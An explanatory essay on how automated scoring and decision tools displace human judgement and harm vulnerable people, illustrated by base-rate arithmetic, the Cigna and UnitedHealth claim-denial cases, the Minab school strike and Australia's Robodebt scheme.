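# When automated analysis replaces human judgement: risks at speed and scale, and for vulnerable people

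## The worry and the terms needed to state it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to sort, score or judge people, either replacing an official's judgement or advising the official. Governments use it to check benefit claims and to choose which families a social worker should visit. Insurers, employers and armies use it too. The software ranges from an income limit written into a database query to models that learn patterns from huge numbers of past cases, and it can process far more cases than staff could. Critics worry that officials stop making the decisions issued in their names, and that the people least able to cope with mistakes are the ones harmed by them.

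### One claim, from data to letter

Ana, an invented claimant, looks after elderly people in their homes. She works irregular shifts for two employers and receives a monthly benefit that falls as her wages rise. One employer reports her October pay three weeks late. The benefit agency's database therefore shows very low wages for October and nearly double her actual wages for November, although Ana declared both months correctly.

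Each night a program reads the agency's records and gives every claim a risk score, a number that expresses how likely some outcome is, in this case that the claimant has misstated her income. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguishes three kinds of system: rules-based systems, which apply a fixed legal formula and predict nothing; predictive scoring, which uses a statistical formula that a person can inspect; and machine-learning models, whose logic exists only as weights learned from data. Ana's agency uses machine learning. The difference hardly matters for her, because a handwritten rule comparing declared wages with recorded wages would also have flagged her.

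Ana's score for November is 0.3. The agency's threshold, the score above which it acts on a case, is 0.1, so the program flags her claim and queues it for a reviewer, whose job is to check the system's output. The reviewer has forty other claims that day. She sees the score and the mismatch in wages and accepts the recommended action. An override, a decision to depart from what the system recommends, would have required a phone call to the employer. Two days later the agency sends Ana a letter that suspends her payment and gives her fourteen days to produce payslips.

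Real systems work in a similar way, with important differences. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Its model uses household size, income, housing costs and a few other facts to predict whether a household's benefit is wrong by more than a set tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024). It then ranks the cases, and reviewers work down from the top until their hours run out, so nobody has to choose a threshold for review. Even cases near the top may contain no error.

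Anyone interpreting a score also needs to know exactly what outcome it predicts. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the states that have invested in AI to flag problems in SNAP cases. The programme's national payment error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, but it includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and most of the errors are unintentional. A high score on such a model is therefore not evidence of fraud, since the household may have made an innocent mistake or may have been underpaid.

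### Wrong flags and the base rate

Ana is a false positive, because the system flagged her and the suspicion is wrong. A false negative is a person the system does not flag even though the suspicion would have been correct. The number of each depends partly on the quality of the agency's model and partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which what the agency is looking for is present.

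Invented figures show how strong the effect is. Suppose the agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 misstate income, a base rate of 2 percent. The system flags 80 percent of the misstated claims and 5 percent of the correct ones. It therefore produces 1,600 justified flags and 4,900 unjustified ones, so about three flags in four fall on someone who did nothing wrong. If the base rate were 20 percent, the same system would produce 16,000 justified flags and 4,000 unjustified ones, and only one flag in five would be a mistake. A reviewer should give a flag more weight at the higher base rate, but she cannot tell from a single file what the base rate is.

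### Why a prediction is not yet a decision

If the agency's scores are accurate probabilities, Ana's score of 0.3 means that her declaration was more likely right than wrong. The agency still suspended her payments because it had chosen 0.1 as the threshold for suspension.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, base their account of fairness on this distinction. A prediction estimates something unknown about a person, and a decision combines that estimate with other considerations. A bank deciding on a loan, for example, weighs the chance of repayment along with the interest rate and its business strategy. They argue that a prediction model cannot be unfair by itself, because people's lives change only when someone acts on its output. They also assign the two tasks to separate roles, often held by different departments or companies. The modeller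 is responsible for making a sound prediction and telling the decision-maker what they need to know, and the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences. One can accept the distinction and still think it gives modellers too little responsibility when they know how a client will use the score.

The threshold for acting on a claim that may be wrong depends on the harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is wrong. Count the harm of acting against a correct claim as 1, and the harm of missing a wrong one as *c*. The expected harm is then 1 − *p* from acting and *p* × *c* from leaving the claim alone, so acting does less harm on average when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) gives this formula and applies it to chemotherapy. If leaving a cancer untreated is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly, doctors should treat once the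 probability of cancer exceeds 20 percent.

The same formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values a threshold implies. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that a threshold of 0.1 treats getting the positive cases right as nine times as important as getting the negative ones right. Ana's agency therefore behaves as if one missed misstatement were as bad as nine wrongful suspensions, whether or not anyone there held that view. That ratio might be sensible if a flag led only to a phone call, but it is hard to defend when a flag stops someone's rent money. An agency that thought a wrongful suspension was four times as bad as a missed misstatement would set the threshold at 0.8, and Ana would not have received the letter.

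Using one threshold for everybody can also be a mistake, because the same error harms some people more than others. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study this problem for decisions of the same form in medicine, lending and fraud detection. They judge a decision rule by its maximum regret, the largest loss of welfare it could cause compared with the best choice made in full knowledge of the probabilities. In one constructed case with four groups whose stakes differ widely, a planner who knows every group's true probability but applies a single threshold to all of them has a maximum regret of at least 0.28. A planner who has no data on the probabilities but chooses for each group according to its stakes has a lower maximum regret, 0.20. This worst-case result from an artificial example does not justify discarding scores,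 but it does show that better prediction may not make up for ignoring how much each group stands to lose.

### Who makes the decision

A system provides decision support when an official uses its output as advice and then decides, whereas a decision is automated when the output takes effect without such a person. Much law depends on this difference. For example, the European Union's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies on human oversight, including this one.

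The Dutch student-grant office shows how an agency can cross this line gradually. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the office introduced computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters, then gradually used them to assess applications. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

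The office had moved its reviewers from approving each case to watching for exceptions. Approving each case at least puts every file in front of a reviewer, though perhaps for only a few seconds. When reviewers watch for exceptions, they see only the cases that someone or something brings to their attention, so a wrong decision stands if nobody contests it. After 1986, the student had to notice the error and start the review.

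Official descriptions do not always settle which arrangement is in use. In October 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told a member of parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", in an answer that UK Parliament published as *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A month later IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) that the department was testing a model to select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are compatible, since a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not lead to a fraud investigation. The test is decision support on paper, but whether it is in practice depends on what staff do with the claims the model selects.

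### Why officials had discretion, and why governments distrust it

Teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers deal with citizens face to face and have wide freedom, or discretion, in handing out benefits and penalties. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their daily choices add up to the policy that citizens actually experience. He gave three reasons why discretion persists. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format. Many also call for a response to the particular person, because society wants from its agencies "not only impartiality" but some compassion for special circumstances. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and their clients' belief that workers can help them, which lends the welfare state legitimacy.

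Without human judgement, an assessment can produce absurd results. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes an automated assessment for state-provided carers that asked whether the person had any foot problems. The assessor recorded none, because the person was an amputee. Anyone free to use their own judgement would have seen what the question was for. Similarly, an official who knew that Ana's employer always reports late could have closed her case in a minute.

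Human officials have also used discretion unfairly, however. In the older Dutch grant office that Bovens and Zouridis describe, officials could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Software would not make such a chance observation, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly in agencies that relied fully on expert systems. Green likewise finds that algorithms appeal to governments because they promise accuracy and consistency, while unelected officials are feared to be biased or arbitrary. Lipsky himself thought that heavy caseloads forced workers to process people in bulk, at worst through favouritism and stereotyping. A fair assessment of software has to compare it with officials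 working under those caseloads.

Automation moves much of the discretion to the people who write the system, who must settle what a vague legal term means before the first case arrives. The designers of the Dutch student-grant system had to turn the rules on travel expenses into code, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. A misreading in the code applies to every student it covers, so it can harm more people than one prejudiced clerk could.

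### What makes a person vulnerable

Vulnerability is better understood as a relation between a person and a situation. A person is vulnerable when they are more likely to face a wrong decision, or less able to correct or absorb it. Policies often list vulnerable groups instead, such as children, disabled people or migrants, which is convenient but doesn't show how the harm comes about. Ana's irregular shifts make errors in her records more likely, and without savings she cannot wait out a suspension. A neighbour with the same yearly income, but with one employer and a little money in the bank, is much less exposed to the same system. Even a wealthy surgeon is vulnerable for two weeks if she is in hospital when a letter with a fourteen-day deadline arrives.

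The two sides of the definition often depend on the same facts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) considers a hypothetical welfare system in which low income and irregular work mark an applicant as needing help, and mistakes in those same entries do serious damage. Serbia's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, is a real case. According to Frota, it excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, disproportionately Roma and people with disabilities, often because of stale or misclassified data. The system counted cars long since sold for scrap against their former owners and flagged a donation for a funeral as income. Its design also restricted the home visits that social workers could have used to correct the data.

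Dependence makes errors harder to fight. Lipsky observed that poor people must take whatever welfare, health care and housing arrangements their community provides, and that a client who speaks up forcefully risks antagonising the workers whose help she needs. Ana has only one benefit agency, while a dissatisfied bank customer can usually switch banks.

### The argument in four claims

Some critics object to this whole way of deciding. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, hold that decisions which rest on predictions about individuals share a set of recurring flaws, and that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer shows how it avoids them. That position puts the burden of proof on the developer. A more common form of the worry takes the burden on itself, because it rests on four claims about what happens in practice:

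1. When analysis is fast or covers very many people, the human named as the decider often does not decide.
2. Reviewers often miss wrong outputs.
3. The harm falls hardest on people who are already vulnerable.
4. The result is worse than human judgement would have given.

Together, the four premises support the conclusion that automated analysis at speed and scale removes a human judgement that would have protected vulnerable people, and that the remaining human check does not make up for the loss. The conclusion depends on all four premises, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

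Officials might really decide, weighing the score against what they know. A bad outcome is then a human decision made on poor advice, and better advice may be enough to fix the problem. Officials might instead accept most scores with little scrutiny but still catch the wrong ones, so that their passivity does little damage. Psychologists have reason to doubt this because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system raises no alert, despite available information to the contrary. But how often reviewers fail has to be measured. Errors might also be common and left uncorrected by officials, yet fall evenly across the population or mostly on people who can easily get them fixed. That would be bad administration, but not the particular injustice that critics describe.

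The comparison with human judgement is the easiest of the four to take for granted. Ana's wrongful suspension would still be a harm if the clerk who used to handle her file had suspended twice as many honest claimants on a hunch. But going back to the clerk would then leave claimants like Ana worse off, so the agency would need a better system or need to use its current one better.

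## When advice becomes the decision

Ana's reviewer could have questioned the file but accepted the recommended action, and the agency's records list the reviewer as the person who suspended the payment. The critics' first claim is that in cases like this, the named person often did not make the decision.

Displacement occurs when a system's output settles the case in practice, whatever a person's formal role. We can test for it by asking what the reviewer would have done with the same file if the program had recommended paying Ana as usual. The reviewer made the decision if she would have reached the same view of the evidence, but her signature added nothing if she would have signed whichever recommendation the program made. Most reviewers probably think hard about some files and approve others with little thought, so displacement is a matter of degree.

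Displacement differs from lawful full automation, in which the organisation admits that no person decides, as at the Dutch student-grant office after 1986. Under displacement, the organisation says an official decides, so legal safeguards reserved for automated decisions may never apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling by treating a credit score as an automated decision where lenders draw strongly on it. On an organisation chart, real decision support looks the same as displacement, since both have a system that recommends and a person who signs.

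Outsiders can rarely test whether a reviewer would have decided differently had the system's output been different, but they can examine her working conditions. She needs enough time to look at the case, and information that does not come from the system, because otherwise she can only check the output against its own premises. She also needs the authority to depart from the output, and no penalty for doing so. If any of these four conditions is missing, that is strong evidence that the system has displaced her judgement. Full authority is of little use, for example, to a reviewer with two seconds per case. Meeting all four is weaker evidence that she makes the decision, because she may still defer to the output.

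### Time: the Cigna claims

The time test starts with simple arithmetic:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes available to each ÷ cases

Ana's reviewer has 41 claims and, say, 450 working minutes, or about 11 minutes per claim. That is enough time to read a file, but perhaps not to wait for a payroll office to call back.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a list of the tests and treatments that the American health insurer Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. A program compares each claim with the list and turns down those that don't match. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors met this requirement by signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.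 Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, doctors spent about 100 hours in total on two months of denials. One medical director's workload provides a check that does not depend on the 1.2-second figure. She rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had spent 320 hours in those months on nothing else, she would have had under ten seconds per claim. Giving each of the 300,000 claims five minutes would have required about 78 doctors working full time over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more doctors.

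The decisions were really made when someone edited the list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to it. In a presentation, the company estimated that it would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. It also acknowledged that patients would have a worse experience and might pay more themselves. Cigna added the test. Whoever approved the change weighed its costs against its benefits, but the doctors who signed the resulting denials had no chance to do so.

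According to the same presentation, however, Cigna had until then paid for the nerve test "for all conditions without review". Checking a cheap claim cost more than paying it. For this test, PxDx therefore replaced automatic approval, not careful medical review, with automatic denial for certain diagnoses. Patients were still worse off, because a denial left them with a bill.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims unexamined, and that patients do not lose care because the reviews follow treatment. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson said that the company uses PxDx to speed up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. The Hospitalist reported that two members then sued in California, alleging that Cigna had broken the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective"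 review. The federal court there issued a published ruling in the case in 2025. California has also passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, one of several state measures against AI-driven denials, although PxDx needed only a table of permitted pairs.

### Time: a thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir builds for the US military. Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps staff rank them. It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents.

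A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is the interval between strikes, not the time spent reviewing each target, so it isn't comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds. Staff work in parallel, so fifty analysts on duty around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target on that day alone. Much of the work also came earlier. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes target lists that analysts had built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised, with a further human check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Outsiders can't calculate the review time without knowing how many reviewers there were and how many hours they worked.

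There is better evidence that time was short. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials said that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, and that the pace of the opening assault left less time for additional confirmations. The regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. By the formula, one person checking every target during the first day, without sleeping, would have had 86 seconds for each, while ten people would have had about 14 minutes.

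One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 168, and AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) notes that there is no final count. US databases listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard base, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

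Accounts of the cause differ on how much Maven contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled and checked the list. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a fixed site chosen in advance. In September, Bloomberg's sources blamed bad intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Maven. Some users apparently expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

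A third account fits displacement poorly. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) that databases displayed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a senior officer had to approve a target before it could join a strike list. If this is right, the officers used their authority to override the one automated output that gave a reason for caution. They may also have had a way to check the intelligence. The Decoder describes an optional step called target vetting, which tests its accuracy, and says it is unclear whether anyone began it.

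Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on the authority test alone when he discussed the strike in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), he said the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision" and he thought the military had followed it, but he did not know exactly how it had used the models. The Next Web finds these statements hard to reconcile. They are compatible if the principle requires only that an officer approve each target, but such a principle is weak because it allows the officer to approve a target in seconds using a ten-year-old record.

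The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran held the United States responsible for the strike. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The US government rejects the mission's findings, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its own. There is good evidence so far that the Minab strike relied on bad information that was not checked enough. The evidence that Maven's output replaced a human decision is weaker, because it comes from anonymous officials and there is a competing report that commanders knowingly went ahead. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

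### Penalty: the UnitedHealth lawsuit

A reviewer with enough time, information and formal authority to depart from a system's advice may still follow it because departing from it would count against her at work. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns nH Predict, a tool used by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. The tool uses a patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities to predict the care they will need after leaving hospital, including how many days they will stay in a rehabilitation facility. Families of two patients who had died sued the company in 2023. The patients had private insurance plans under Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65.

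The news site STAT had investigated the tool before the lawsuit. It reported internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected (Hilton, 2025, *Minnesota judge*). For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left practically no room for judgement. If it applied to an employee's average, she could give one patient three extra days only by taking three days from others. Either way, she would have a reason to follow the prediction even if no rule required it.

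The plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), go further in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, alleging that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from the tool's recommendations. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. It told Hilton that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that its care staff use the tool to suggest services and help families plan. Both descriptions could be true of the same office, because a medical director might formally make every decision but receive the case from a coordinator whose performance review depends on matching the tool's prediction.

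No court has yet found that this happened. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* (2026) explains that these claims depend on the company's policy documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If the plaintiffs can prove displacement, the company would therefore have broken a promise to its customers as well as followed poor practice.

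On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of seven disputed categories. They include performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, which could show directly whether staff were penalised for departing from the tool's predictions. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (2026), the company must also name the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 members of the proposed class. The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's source code. The loss is limited because the code would show how the tool predicts the length of a stay, not what happens to staff who disagree with it. The order decides which documents are relevant, not whether the allegations are true.

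The plaintiffs' strongest figure comes from a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 percent in 2019, when it began using the tool, to 22.7 percent in 2022. The timing suggests the tool may have contributed, and the judge cited it as a reason to order documents from before 2019 as a baseline. But new coverage policies or a different mix of patients could also have raised the rate, and even if the tool caused the increase, that would not show that staff were afraid to depart from its advice.

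Employers can also penalise slowness, which makes the time test and the penalty test hard to separate. A later ProPublica report, republished by PNHP, a campaign group of American doctors, describes Cigna dashboards that listed handling times for its reviewers of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and four and a half for a decision on hospital discharge. One doctor recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job". A reviewer under such a target is allowed to override the system, but she risks missing the target if finding a reason takes longer than agreeing.

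### Authority: when a review only repeats the calculation

Suppose a program uses the answers to a questionnaire to set a person's weekly hours of home care. An assessor visits a man with severe epilepsy on a good day and records, correctly, that he can wash and cook unaided. The program awards him four hours. The assessor knows that he cannot safely be alone in a kitchen and thinks he needs twenty, but the software has no field for her opinion. The man asks for a review. A senior official agrees with the assessor but can only order a new assessment, which uses the same questions and formula.

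Everyone in this story has time and good information, and nobody fears for their job, but they still cannot use their judgement to change the result. Some Australian assessments for care or disability support reportedly work similarly, with a review that can only send the case back through the system.

Sending a case back for a new assessment corrects the mistake if the first assessor ticked the wrong box. It doesn't help when the answers are accurate but the formula suits the person badly, as with the amputee whose assessment recorded no foot problems. In those cases, somebody needs the power to set the hours directly, or at least to add a fact that the questionnaire leaves out.

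There is a reasonable argument for not letting assessors override the formula, because two people with the same needs should get the same hours, and assessors who can adjust awards freely may favour people who argue well. An agency could keep most of that consistency by requiring a written reason for each override and publishing how often assessors use them. If it bans overrides altogether, assessors will work around the ban. Those who can still edit the answers can change "cooks unaided" to "needs help", for example, until the formula produces the award they think is right. The records will then be false, and anyone who later uses them to improve the formula will be using inaccurate data.

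### Information: who selects the facts

A summary can displace a reviewer without recommending anything. The UK Home Office has tested a language model that gives officials deciding asylum claims a short summary of the applicant's interview, whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told Parliament in an answer that decision-makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is "an aid to case working" (*Asylum*, 2026).

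In an invented interview, a man says on page 6 that police arrested him in 2019 over a leaflet and released him the next day. On page 41, answering a question about his family, he mentions that officers came to his brother's house last month and asked where he was. The summary includes the arrest but leaves out the visit. The official reads the summary carefully, spends half an hour on her reasoning, and refuses the claim because nothing suggests that the police are still interested in him. She has time, full authority and no fear of a penalty, and her conclusion is reasonable given what she has read. But the omission decided the case before she began, and because the summary made no recommendation, no record will show that she followed one.

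The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives some idea of how often this might happen. Officials given AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster than a comparison group, which implies they took about 49 minutes rather than 72. Before officials received the summaries, specialists read them all and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or had information missing. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, and none of the faults identified came from the tool.

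That last result is reassuring about the summaries officials saw, but those had already passed a specialist's check. The pilot did not measure what officials would do with the other 9 percent, which is what matters for displacement. If the department dropped the check and the error rate stayed the same, about one claimant in eleven would have a faulty summary on file. Keeping the check would use up some of the time saved. The 11 officials interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but that is a small sample, and the official in the invented case would not have thought so either.

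Of the 26 people who answered the survey, about six (23 percent) were not fully confident in the summaries. Confidence was also hard to justify, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said this was why they saved little time, presumably because they searched for the passages themselves.

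The official therefore saves time only by giving up some of her independence from the model. If she reads all 50 pages as closely as before, she saves none. To save the 23 minutes, she has to read the summary and skim the rest, relying on the summary to include what matters on page 41. References would help only in part, because she could use them to check what the summary includes but not to find what it omits. The risk is lower when she conducted the interview herself and uses the summary to refresh her memory, as some officials in the pilot did. Tired officials also miss things on page 41, so a fair trial would count omissions with and without summaries.

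The department's second tool searches its guidance on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, and saved officials 37 minutes per case. Its designers require officials to open the full guidance document. But according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law network, both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of merely organising the sources. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group say this opens the way to legal challenges. In 2026 a minister said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that the interview summaries were not yet in operational use.

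### When agreement is not evidence

A low override rate does not prove that a reviewer has stopped deciding, though critics often treat it as proof. Suppose a system is right in 99 percent of 10,000 cases and its reviewer agrees with it in 99 percent of them. The system produces 100 wrong outputs and the reviewer overrides 100 outputs, but we cannot tell from the agreement rate whether she overrode the wrong ones.

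Assume that each case has only two possible outcomes, so that overriding a correct output always produces an error. Four reviewers could then have these records:

| Reviewer | Agreement with the system | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides only wrong outputs | 99% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Half her overrides are right | 99% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
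| Overrides at random | 99% | about 1 | about 99 | about 198 |

Three of these reviewers have the same agreement rate, but one removes every error, another nearly doubles the number of errors, and the third changes 100 people's results without changing the total number of errors. A low agreement rate would be no more informative, since a reviewer who overturned a fifth of all outputs at random would look independent.

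The useful figure is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Measuring it from ordinary cases takes a lot of work when the system is this accurate, because someone would have to re-examine about 10,000 cases to find 100 errors. An organisation can measure it with less effort by planting wrong outputs among the real ones and stopping any that the reviewer accepts before they affect anyone. This puts the thought experiment about Ana's file into practice. The second reviewer in the table would reject every planted error, and the fourth would reject about one in a hundred.

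The planted cases need to resemble the system's real mistakes, and reviewers must handle them under their usual conditions. A reviewer who catches an obvious error on a quiet training day may still miss a late payroll report when she has forty other claims to clear. A missed error helps assess the reviewer only if the evidence against the output was in the file. If that evidence is on page 41 of a transcript she has no time to read, or in a database that does not connect to hers, even an excellent reviewer will approve the wrong output, so replacing her will not help.

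## How one error reaches many people

A reviewer who overlooks a late payroll report harms one claimant, but a program that treats late payroll reports as undeclared income harms every claimant whose employer reports late, each time this happens.

Errors are scattered when they occur independently, as when one clerk mistypes a date and another misreads a payslip. They are systematic when one faulty rule causes the same error in every case it covers. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a mistake. It will make about 1,000 mistakes, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. If it instead applies one rule that has a 1 percent chance of being wrong for everybody, the expected number of mistakes is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

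A program applies its rule to every case, even when the rule is wrong. People make systematic errors too, for example when an office manual misstates the law and clerks follow it, but some clerks will misremember the manual or ignore it. Software can also make scattered errors, such as attaching a stranger's wages to a claimant's file.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found it "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how staff checked for overpayments before the scheme. The Department of Human Services compared the income people declared with the pay their employers reported to the tax office. Each year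 it picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply exact pay details. The department would claim a debt only after these checks.

Robodebt dropped most of these steps. The department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate. It asked each recipient to go online and explain the mismatch. If the recipient did not reply, sent nothing the department accepted, or agreed that the tax office's figure was right, the program spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had named, often the whole tax year, or 26 fortnights. Wherever the average was high enough to have reduced the benefit, the program calculated an overpayment.

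Australian law, however, bases these benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. A woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, or $2,000 a fortnight, then lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have failed to declare $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits.

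A hypothetical benefit might pay her $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by $450, so over 13 fortnights she would supposedly owe $5,850, when in fact she owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the bill to $6,435. The errors do not cancel out over the year, because averaging understates her pay only in the months when she claimed no benefit.

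Every figure that went into this calculation was correct, so better data would not have helped her. The formula would give the right answer for somebody who earned $1,000 every fortnight all year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely among people without standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely among students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

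Frota classifies Robodebt as a rules-based system, not machine learning, and its central operation was a division that anyone could do on paper. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff did the work but still relied on the tax office's figures when a recipient did not respond. An officer who followed that procedure would also have charged the woman in the example. The online platform increased the volume. After the platform's full launch in September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had once examined in a year.

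### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a debt existed. Under the scheme, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it inferred from the average that a person had under-reported income and invited them to rebut this. It demanded repayment from recipients who failed to do so.

People could need evidence that was five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Many letters went to addresses that former recipients had left years before. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

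The department's pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact, so it had reason to expect that it would decide most cases by averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. Some had logged on and confirmed their annual earnings, but the department had not warned them that it would use that figure for averaging.

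Some of the 99,404 had been overpaid, so not all were false positives. For them, the amount was wrong and the demand did not explain how the department had calculated it. But the averages could not distinguish these people from those who owed nothing, and by design nobody in the department looked at most of the files.

### The base rate when everyone is checked

The department's old method picked the cases most likely to involve an overpayment. A system that works further down the list reviews cases where an overpayment is less likely, so the base rate of overpayments falls. The Royal Commission thought the earlier manual reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money for the years in question.

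When fraud is rare, an automated check used at scale can harm many honest claimants. Suppose the hypothetical system from the earlier example, which catches 80 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones, checks 1,000,000 claims and 1 percent are fraudulent. It flags 8,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones, so only about 14 percent of its 57,500 flags are correct. If 2 percent of claims were fraudulent, about 25 percent of its flags would be correct.

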